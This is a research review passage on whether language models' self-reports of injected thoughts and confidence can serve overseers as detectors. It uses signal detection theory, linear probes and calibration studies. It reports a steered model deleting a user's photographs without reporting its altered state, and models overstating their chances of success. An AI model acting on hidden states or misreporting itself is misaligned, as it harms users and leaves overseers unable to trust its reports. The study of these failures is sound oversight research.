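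Models' ability to name an injected concept may also be fragile. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in a search over layers and injection strengths, judged by Lindsey's strict standard, which requires the model to name the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald did get some correct names from the same model, so the result evidently depends on the details of the set-up. If models can detect an injection without identifying the concept, that would explain why the strict standard is so hard to meet.

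The best opposing evidence comes from *Latent Introspection*, where the vector was no longer active when a Qwen 32B model had to say which of nine concepts it had received. The researchers measured, in bits, how much the model's answers revealed about the concept. If the nine concepts were equally likely, answers that always identified the right one would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and guesses unrelated to the concept would carry 0. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits, which rose to 1.05 when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work.

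The answers contained about a third of the information needed to identify the concept every time, whereas always answering "apple" regardless of the injection would have provided none. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to mention it. Switching off the vector does not erase its effects on the activations that the model stored earlier, and those effects could still make the model more likely to say the word.

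An overseer should trust a report's claim that something is wrong more than its description of the problem. A report such as "something is wrong, and it concerns apples" may be worth following up even if the part about apples is mistaken.

### Which false-positive rate an overseer needs

The gaslight results show that a model's specificity can be nearly perfect on one set of cases and poor on another, with the state absent from both. An empty control trial is about the easiest such case, because nothing in it resembles an injection. Any detector that responds to odd states will give no positive reports there, even if it is bad at telling one odd state from another.

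Doctors face the same problem. The study of the anti-Sm antibody compared lupus patients with people who had other conditions. This comparison is harder than one with healthy volunteers, but more useful, because a doctor who orders the test is usually trying to tell lupus from some other illness.

In use, the overall false-positive rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a model raises false alarms in 0.1% of ordinary sessions and in 60% of sessions with manipulative prompts, and that 2% of sessions are of the manipulative kind. The overall rate is:

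0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 60% ≈ 1.3%

The overall false alarm rate is thirteen times the rate for ordinary sessions, and more than nine in ten false alarms come from the 2% of sessions with manipulative prompts. An overseer who ran 3,000 control trials on ordinary prompts would have had no warning of this. The overall rate can also rise quickly, reaching about 6% if users discover that manipulative prompts set off the alarm and such prompts grow to 10% of sessions.

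Which cases matter most depends on what the overseer will do after a yes. An overseer who only wants a reason to look more closely may be glad to hear about a manipulative prompt, even if the model wrongly calls it an injection. The right measure for that purpose is the false-positive rate on ordinary sessions. But if the overseer will draw a specific conclusion from a yes, such as that someone has tampered with the model, the control trials must include the other things that could have produced the same answer. For questions about conduct, these would be honest attempts at tasks where other attempts involved cheating.

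Another useful comparison is with a reader who has no access to the model's activations, since a report can be correct just because the text gives the answer away. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed a model sentences with labels derived from its own activations, then had it predict the labels of new sentences. The model did well, and they took this as a sign that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues found that the text in this experiment gave the answers away.

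But the labels were related to the meaning of the sentences, for example whether they described something unethical. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, before any processing by the model's layers, and these matched or beat the model. When they built labels that still came from the activations but were unrelated to the meaning, the model's accuracy fell to about what it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

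They found the same in a second experiment, where models had to judge how strongly their own knowledge (the capital of France is Paris) competed with a false statement in the prompt (it is Rome). With three classes to choose from, Gemma-3-27B classified the strength of its own knowledge correctly 48% of the time. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" from the prompt was correct 57% of the time.

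Concept injection avoids this problem by keeping the text the same, but most questions an overseer would ask lack this control. If a simple classifier can predict the model's answers from the transcript, those answers may be accurate and still add nothing to what the overseer could have learned without asking.

### How much the alternatives explain

In December 2026, Shiller reproduced a year of these experiments and examined, among other factors, models' habit of denying that they have any mental states, which is tied to their picture of themselves as AIs. This habit complicates comparisons between models.

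Shiller concludes that such factors weaken the case for introspection, on the premise that we shouldn't assume current methods of training language models are likely to produce it. Not everyone will share that premise. Someone who expects capable models to develop introspection anyway would need less evidence, and could read the same mixed results as early signs of an unreliable ability. Shiller also thinks definitive conclusions are out of reach for now.

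A push towards yes doesn't explain everything. In *Latent Introspection*, adding the information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the longer prompt had simply made the model say yes 40% of the time, false positives would have risen to about 40%.

By the logit argument, an equal push can look very unequal when one question starts from a much lower chance of a yes, so these figures need some care. But for an equal push to produce this result, the chance of a yes on control trials must have started at only about 0.003%, roughly a hundredth of the chance on injection trials. The injection would then already have been making a large difference before the prompt changed. In either case, the model was reacting to the injection, and the new prompt made the reaction visible.

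A simple bias toward answering yes is an unlikely explanation for the larger models' reports, given this evidence, the settings at which Qwen3-235B most often answered yes about its own injected thoughts, and studies of the circuits involved. None of this counts against the possibility that the models are reacting to unusual states in general, which would produce the same figures. That possibility is now the more important concern for an overseer because it involves false positives that empty control trials cannot reveal.

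People outside the AI companies can also help resolve this doubt. They cannot inject a vector into Claude, but a gaslight trial doesn't require an injection. Anyone who can send a Claude model a message can explain the experiment to it, steer it with text alone, and count how often it reports an injected thought.

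## Telling a high reporting threshold from a missing signal

When Claude Opus 4.1 fails to report an injected thought, it may have no internal signal of the injection, or it may have a signal too weak to meet its threshold for reporting. Either could explain misses in four trials out of five. An overseer needs to know which, because lowering the threshold helps only if there is a signal.

Signal detection theory measures two things separately: how well someone can tell two conditions apart, and how much evidence they want before saying yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from radiology. In the 1940s, the profession was disturbed to find that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that some radiologists wanted more evidence than others before they called an image abnormal.

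### Two bell curves and a threshold

The theory assumes that every trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which a single number can represent. For concept injection, this would be evidence that something was injected. The amount varies from trial to trial, even among control trials, where nothing was injected. A plot of the amounts from control trials forms a bell curve, and the amounts from injection trials form a second curve further to the right, because injections add evidence on average. Where the curves overlap, the same amount of evidence could come from either kind of trial.

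The model answers yes when the evidence exceeds its reporting threshold. The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of the injection curve above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of the control curve above it. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The hit rate can rise while the false-positive rate falls only if the curves overlap less.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two people taking a memory test for faces. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise 50% of the new ones. Both results fit the same pair of curves, with peaks about two standard deviations apart, so the two people's memories are about equally good. The first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74% because the second says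 "old" on weaker evidence.

Language models can differ in the same way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested two small models on when to call a software tool. The models were 65% and 64% accurate, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Here, sensitivity always means the hit rate and d′ measures discriminability, though many authors call d′ sensitivity. Calculating d′ requires a function z, where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

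Put the peak of the control curve at 0, the peak of the injection curve at d′ and the threshold at k. The share of the control curve above k is the false-positive rate F, which makes z(F) equal to −k. The share of the injection curve above k is the hit rate H, which makes z(H) equal to d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The usual measure of the threshold, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the two peaks, or k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates, this is:

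c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

At the neutral threshold, where c is 0, the model's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate. A positive c means the model is biased toward answering no. In Wixted's example, the first person has a c of 0 and the second a c of about −1.

### A worked example

Suppose a model reports 10 of 50 injections and raises no false alarms in 100 control trials. These figures are close to Lindsey's for Opus 4.1, although Lindsey counted a hit only if the model also named the concept.

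The hit rate is 20%, and z(0.2) is −0.84. The observed false-positive rate is 0%, and z(0) is minus infinity because a bell curve never quite reaches zero. This would make d′ infinite, which means perfect discrimination, even though the model missed 40 of 50 injections. The true false-positive rate is presumably above zero but too low to have produced a false positive in 100 trials.

A standard correction is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials. The documentation of sdt-metrics, a software library for these calculations, credits it to a 1995 paper by Hautus. It gives:

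- H = 10.5 / 51 = 20.6%, so z(H) = −0.82
- F = 0.5 / 101 = 0.5%, so z(F) = −2.58
- d′ = −0.82 + 2.58 = 1.76
- c = −½(−0.82 − 2.58) = 1.70

The peaks are about 1.8 standard deviations apart, and the threshold is 1.7 standard deviations above the neutral point. With the same two curves, other thresholds would produce very different results:

| Threshold (c) | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
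| −1 | 97% | 55% |
| 0 (neutral) | 81% | 19% |
| 1 | 45% | 3% |
| 1.7 (the example) | 21% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 | 5% | 0.04% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen injection trial produces more evidence than a randomly chosen control trial. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect discrimination. For two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC depends only on d′, and in this example it is about 0.89.

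The model in the example is therefore quite good at telling the two kinds of trial apart, and its silence comes mostly from a high threshold. This would be easy to miss using the simpler measure of sensitivity minus false-positive rate, which is 20 percentage points at the model's actual threshold and 62 at the neutral one, although the curves are the same. Stanislaw and Todorov list it among the measures that mix discriminability with willingness to say yes.

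### Why the estimate is fragile

The d′ value of 1.76 depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is uncertain because no false alarms were observed. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, with the same hit rate, d′ would be 1.1, and a neutral threshold would catch 70% of injections. If the true rate were 0.1%, d′ would be 2.3, and a neutral threshold would catch 87%.

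The number of control trials also affects d′, because the correction gives a lower estimated false-positive rate when more trials pass without a false alarm. With 10 hits in 50 and no false alarms, d′ is 1.3 after 30 control trials, 1.8 after 100 and 2.5 after 1,000. A single false alarm in 100 control trials would reduce it from 1.8 to about 1.4. If two models never raised a false alarm, a difference in their d′ may therefore reflect little more than the number of control trials each was given.

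The formulas also assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no answers can't test this, since a single hit rate and false-positive rate will always fit some pair of bell curves of equal width. Testing it requires graded answers, such as ratings from 1 to 6. Each boundary between neighbouring ratings acts as a separate threshold, so six ratings give five points on the ROC curve. If the curves are equally wide, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the signal curve is wider.

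Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran this test on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models answered factual questions, and Cacioli used the probability each model gave its own answer as evidence that it was correct. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so the assumption of equal widths failed for all three.

Evidence about injected thoughts may behave differently from evidence about facts. If the slope for injected thoughts were 0.6, the AUROC in the worked example would be 0.73 instead of 0.89, and a threshold with 19% false positives would catch 58% of injections instead of 81%. When the injection curve is wide, some injections exceed even a strict threshold, although the typical injection is hard to tell from a control trial.

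Differences between concepts can mislead in a similar way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 500 concepts 100 times each. The model never detected 63 of them, including "irony" and "pillows", but detected 55 others, including "garlic" and "scorpions", at least 90% of the time. In an extreme case, a model would always detect one concept in five and have no evidence of the others. Its hit rate would be 20%, as in the worked example. Lowering the threshold until it raised false alarms in 19% of control trials would bring the hit rate to only 35%, because the extra yeses would be guesses. The results for each concept are therefore worth checking before calculating one d′ for all of them.

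Cacioli found that raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, changed the AUROC as well as the threshold. Raising the temperature therefore doesn't trace out a single ROC curve, as changing only the threshold would.

### Models whose reports carry almost no signal

Ferrara's study of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, is a contrasting case. While a model worked on a question from a standard benchmark, Ferrara altered its activations by zeroing them, scaling them, adding noise or replacing them with other values. Ferrara then asked the model whether anything about its computation had changed, and compared the answers with those from sham trials, in which nothing had.

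The largest part of the study used 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials on two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, and a statistical test indicated that any advantage over chance was below 0.15 percentage points. A smaller test of all eight models, with 508 usable pairs, gave a combined d′ of 0.00.

Qwen and Mistral reached this result in opposite ways. In the smaller test, Qwen never reported a change, while Mistral reported one in 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials. Mistral's rates imply a d′ of almost 0.4, but they come from only 74 pairs, and its d′ in the larger test was 0.02.

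An AUROC of 0.5 for yes/no answers doesn't by itself rule out a high threshold, because the answers show only whether the evidence exceeded the threshold. A model that always answers no has an AUROC of 0.5 however well it could tell the trials apart. In the worked example, the AUROC is 0.60 for the yes/no answers alone and 0.89 for the evidence behind them. But a high threshold can't explain Mistral's result, because Mistral answered yes nearly all the time. With the d′ of the worked example and false alarms in 90% of sham trials, it would have missed only about one alteration in a thousand.

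Qwen had some evidence below its reporting threshold. Ferrara also asked the models how confident they were, and although Qwen always answered "no", its average confidence in that answer was 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered ones. Its confidence ratings separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. Even a neutral threshold would therefore give roughly 60% hits and 40% false positives.

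The activations contained much more information than that. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property directly from the activations, to tell altered trials from sham ones. On trials not used in training, the probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe can be expected to find a change at the layer where the experimenter made it, but probes at later layers, closer to where the model forms its answer, also detected it and made no errors on 48 test cases.

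To check that the question and the scoring could register a correct report, Ferrara trained Qwen further to report one kind of alteration. The retrained model answered yes on all 100 altered trials and no on all 100 sham trials. The alterations in these trials had not appeared in its training. Its d′ was 5.15, the highest value this test could produce, because Ferrara's correction replaces rates of 100% and 0% with 99.5% and 0.5%, which are 5.15 standard deviations apart.

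The information was present, and the model could learn to report it, but very little of it affected the original models' answers. Making those models more likely to say yes would have produced many more false alarms and hardly any useful reports.

### Does this contradict the results for Claude?

Ferrara's and Lindsey's results are compatible because their experiments differed. Most of Ferrara's alterations had no particular meaning, whereas Lindsey injected vectors for concepts such as "bread". Opus 4.1 rarely noticed meaningless vectors either. Lindsey also searched for the layer and strength that worked best, while Ferrara's main tests used layer 16 in every model. Ferrara's models were also many times smaller than the ones that detected injections in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, which had 235 and 405 billion parameters.

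A follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), removed some of these differences. It injected vectors for pain, sadness and fear into three open models, the largest being Qwen2.5-32B. The pain vector came from earlier research and represents what distinguishes descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of other feelings. The models worked on a neutral task during the injection and then had to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing.

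Qwen2.5-32B didn't name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials. In its standard version, it reported no change all 17,640 times. At the strength used in the earlier research, keeping the vector active while the model answered made little difference, and no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials. However, a linear probe could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy just before the model began its report. Models that Ferrara trained to report the injected emotion named it correctly in every test.

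The pain vector also affected the model's behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and in 16% to 29% with the sadness vector. A state can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially without appearing in its reports.

Ferrara injected vectors for joy, calm, bread, the ocean and music into the smaller models and looked at the probability of each possible answer. Even below the reporting threshold, these vectors often made the correct label somewhat more likely, mostly in Qwen. The vectors for pain and sadness had no such effect. The same model can therefore have a high threshold for reporting one state and no usable signal in its reports for another.

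Meaningless alterations can't explain the silence in this second study. Model size may be part of the explanation, but not all of it, because Gemma-3-27B detected about a third of injected concepts in *Did I See It or Think It?* despite being smaller than Qwen2.5-32B. The prompts, the models' training and the choice of states could also contribute.

### Sorting a silent model into three cases

A model that rarely reports a state may have a high threshold, it may contain information that doesn't reach its reports, or it may contain no information about the state. The following steps help to tell these apart:

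1. **Collect trials where the truth is known.** They must include cases with the state and cases without it. Count garbled replies separately, because they can distort the result. In Ferrara's first study, alterations made unreadable replies more common, and counting these as "no evidence" instead of leaving them out changed the combined d′ from 0.004 to −0.12.

2. **Ask for more than a yes or no.** Use the probability that the model gives to "yes", or a confidence rating, and calculate the AUROC. Another option is to show the model two cases and ask which one contains the state. It then has to choose one, so a reluctance to say yes no longer matters, and the share of correct choices estimates the AUROC. If the result is clearly above 0.5, the model has evidence that its usual answers don't show, and its threshold is too high to reveal it.

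3. **Reverse the question.** A model may dislike the word "yes" and not be demanding about evidence at all. Dong and colleagues tested this on 16 models by asking whether using a tool was wise and also whether it was a mistake. In four models, a preference for answering "no" explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance to act. The other twelve remained reluctant after allowing for it. For injections, the reversed question could be whether the model's processing was free of interference.

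4. **If graded answers are at chance, train a linear probe.** It should read the activations late in the network, just before the answer, and the test cases should come from tasks that it did not see in training. Compare it with probes trained on shuffled labels. With 48 test cases, Ferrara found that about one shuffled probe in twenty reached 62.5% accuracy by luck. If the real probe does clearly better than the shuffled ones, the information is present but doesn't reach the report.

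5. **If the probe also fails, treat the case as one with no detectable information.** This is a weaker conclusion than the others, because a linear probe finds only simple patterns at the layer where it looks. The model's silence then says nothing about its ability to report, since there may have been nothing to report.

A model can also fall between these two cases. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings contained some evidence, but far less than the probe found in its activations. Lowering its reporting threshold would recover only the evidence in those ratings.

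The result also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, adding the information about introspection raised the Qwen model's d′ from about 0.1 to about 2.2, so the longer prompt did more than lower the threshold. An overseer who tested only the plain prompt would have underestimated what the model could report.

Someone who can only exchange text with a model can do the first three steps, except for reading the probabilities directly. That is enough to identify a high threshold. But if the graded answers are at chance, only someone with access to the model's activations can find out whether it contains information it isn't reporting.

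## Confidence ratings as a graded self-report

An overseer who asks a yes-or-no question can't control the model's threshold for reporting. If the overseer asks "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" instead, the answer carries more of the model's evidence and the overseer can choose the threshold. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which always denied that Ferrara had altered it, gave confidence ratings that separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647.

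Most research on confidence deals with ordinary questions and tasks, where the state to report is that the model's answer is wrong. Suppose an imaginary model answers 1,000 questions and rates its confidence in each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
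| 40% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The overseer can now flag every answer at or below a chosen level of confidence:

| Flag answers at or below | Wrong answers flagged (sensitivity) | Right answers flagged (false-positive rate) | Answers left | Accuracy of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 4% | 900 | 74% |
| 60% | 57% | 19% | 700 | 81% |
| 80% | 87% | 49% | 400 | 90% |

The lowest cutoff gives few false alarms and many misses, much like Claude's reports of injected thoughts. An overseer who would rather check 340 good answers than miss most of the bad ones can switch to the highest cutoff without changing the model or the question.

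The last two columns show selective answering, in which a system withholds the answers the model is least sure of. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) measures the quality of such a system by its abstention precision, the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. At the lowest cutoff in the example, abstention precision is 70%, whereas withholding answers at random would give 30%, the overall error rate.

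### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same rating. An overseer therefore couldn't use a confidence cutoff to separate the errors from the right answers.

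Confidence ratings can also separate right answers from wrong ones while being badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who gives every wrong answer a confidence of 99%. If every right answer gets 100%, the ratings separate the two perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. In the example above, the gap is 5 percentage points for the 95% group and 10 for each of the others:

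0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 8 percentage points

An overseer with these records could read "95%" as 90%, "80%" as 70% and so on. The calibration error would fall to zero, at least for similar questions, but the AUROC would stay at 0.76 because the order of the ratings wouldn't change. Poor discrimination can't be corrected this way, so it is the more serious fault in a model that an overseer wants to use as a detector.

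The AUROC of confidence also depends on how hard the questions are. On questions with two possible answers, an ideal judge, whose confidence reflects all the evidence behind its choices, gets 69% right with a d′ of 1, and its confidence has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it gets 84% right and the AUROC is about 0.80. The judge is ideal in both cases, so a higher AUROC may only mean that the questions were easier.

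Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ at which an ideal judge's confidence would separate right from wrong answers as well as the model's confidence does. A model with 84% accuracy and a confidence AUROC of 0.66 has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of about 1. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, called the M-ratio, is then about 0.5, so much of the evidence behind the answers is missing from the ratings. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models generally score weak to moderate on such measures.

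### Stated confidence on real tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. They switched off step-by-step reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable models were not generally better at this, although the Claude models showed an improving trend.

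A second experiment offered each model nine paid tasks in a row. The model could decline a task, or accept it and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every task would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

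Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. GPT-4.1 changed little, and its profit stayed near zero. Both models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, which suggests that the problem was the estimates.

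Working through a task does not always help a model judge its chances of success. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 500 software problems and asked for an estimate after each use of a tool. Only four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting an answer than at the first step, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Metacognition in LLMs* describes a similar result, in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made their self-assessment worse.

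*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's stated confidence and the probability it gives to its answer measure different things, and that stated confidence is mostly too high. Post-training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less calibrated, possibly because such training tends to reward confident answers.

An experimenter can also study confidence without asking for a rating. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) first tested which questions a model could answer, then let it answer or delegate questions. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate the questions it finds hard. Leading models released since early 2024 show increasing evidence of this ability, though it remains limited. A follow-up, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, attributes some of the differences between models to their thresholds for delegating,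 so experimenters need to separate threshold from discrimination even in tests without self-reports.

### Does "I don't know" show the same pattern?

When a question has no good answer, models' refusals largely fit the pattern of being rarely wrong but often missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models decline to answer when they should, such as when a question rests on a false premise or leaves out necessary information. On most of its datasets, nearly all refusals by most models were justified. But on average across the datasets, the six most accurate models declined only 43% to 67% of the questions they should have.

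These miss rates are lower than the 80% for injected thoughts. The share of refusals that were justified differs from specificity because it depends on how many questions were unanswerable. If half were, a model that declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, with 97% of its refusals justified, would wrongly decline about 2% of the answerable ones. The figures also rely on grading by another language model, which agreed with human graders 82.3% of the time, according to *TIAR* (2026).

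More accurate models did not admit ignorance more often. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, a reasoning model, was the most accurate at 81% but declined only 46% of the questions it should have declined. Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from, was 78% accurate and declined 66% of them. The reasoning model may have had the information it needed to decline more often, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to say when it isn't.

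However, the low rate of false alarms depends on the answer format. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models chose "Unknown" when it was added to the possible answers, even on problems they could solve.

### Judging the strength of an injection

Graded and comparative questions can also reveal more about injected concepts. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, the small model whose apparent detections come from a general push towards "yes". Injecting a strong vector at the first layer raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 points on questions about an injected thought and by 3.22 points on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

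The same model did poorly in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where it reported an intervention in 35.8% of injection trials and 19.6% of control trials, a d′ of about 0.5. It also reported an intervention in 32.9% of the trials in which Singh and colleagues had influenced it only through text.

Hahami and colleagues then injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injection. A bias towards answering yes can't help the model here, because the answer is "1" or "2". They also repeated the question with the strengths swapped, so that a preference for one position would cancel out. With injections at an early layer, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths of 2 and 6, compared with 50% for guessing.

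In another test, the model had to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. Its accuracy reached 88% at the best setting, compared with 10% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came at later layers. Hahami and colleagues explain that the model needs many layers to turn the injection into an answer, and that it gradually dampens the injected vector along the way.

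Success on such tasks varies greatly with the concept. In a similar test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct position 69% of the time for one group of concepts and 21% for another.

The model therefore has usable evidence about injections that doesn't show up in its yes-or-no answers. But in these tests the model is told that an injection is present and only has to say where it is or which is stronger. An overseer could use comparisons like these to decide which of several sessions to check first, but not to find out whether any session contains the state.

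### Do the ratings use private information?

A model's rating may be accurate only because it reflects how hard the question looks, which another model could judge just as well.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and grounded. Their example is a model that works out its temperature setting from the style of a sentence it has just written. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like a person learning that they have a fever by reading a thermometer. For them, introspection requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

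When tested, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it from the same text.

Models trained to predict themselves provide better evidence of private information. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%.

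Llama's predictions also became better calibrated. On one task, the average gap between its predictions and the actual frequencies of its answers fell from 23.0 to 8.7. The gap was 21.3 for the separate model trained to predict Llama's behavior. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama can't have learned the frequencies from them. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its answer and then identifies the property it was asked about.

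This ability was narrow. The models could not predict properties of their long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 76.5% of the time. An overseer is likely to care more about this kind of behaviour than about which character comes second in an answer's text.

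In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue that a model may predict itself well simply because it resembles itself, in which case a near-identical model would predict it equally well. They tested 21 open models without special training, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They asked each model which of two sentences was grammatical and compared its answer with the probabilities it gave to each sentence. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

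The two results are compatible, since training may create an ability that untrained models lack. The criticism about twins also matters less to an overseer who has no twin to consult. But Binder and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to know how a model would behave on their tasks can run it.

On confidence, Kadavath and colleagues compared self-prediction with prediction by other models in 2022, and Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive. A much larger test on recent models, Moran and Whiting's *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), had negative results. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks. For a few models, they repeated each question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a graded rating, a method that requires only exchanging text with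 the model.

They compared three ways of predicting whether the model would be right: its own rating, the average yes-or-no answer of all the models, and a simple classifier. The classifier used surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as how often it wrote "maybe" or "wait". The figures are AUROCs:

| Benchmark and model | Own rating | Average of all models | Classifier |
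|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Mixed subjects, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Scientific code, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The average of all the models' ratings was at least about as good as the model's own rating in every row. That doesn't rule out private information, because averaging many ratings also removes noise. Moran and Whiting therefore looked at questions that one model said it could answer and another said it could not. The more confident model was hardly more likely to do better, and this small advantage disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy.

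Mathematics was an exception, but only because reasoning models often solved the problem before rating their confidence. Such a rating is useful, though it reflects the result of an attempt rather than knowledge the model had beforehand. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which questions were hard but differed in how readily they said yes. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking several models than one model about itself.

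Self-reports about behaviour raise a similar doubt, because some of their agreement with behaviour may come from the model staying consistent with its earlier words. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared what 11 leading models said they intended to do with what they did in four tasks. Within one conversation, specific statements of intention matched behaviour about as well as they do in humans. When the statement and the task were in separate conversations, the match collapsed for behaviour that depends on context.

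### Models' estimates of their own capabilities

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports quick experiments in which leading models misjudged their general ability. The models estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Recent models tended to underestimate themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line of models.

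This seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found, but the questions were different and the models were about a year apart. A model can underrate its position on a general scale and still overrate its chance of completing a particular task.

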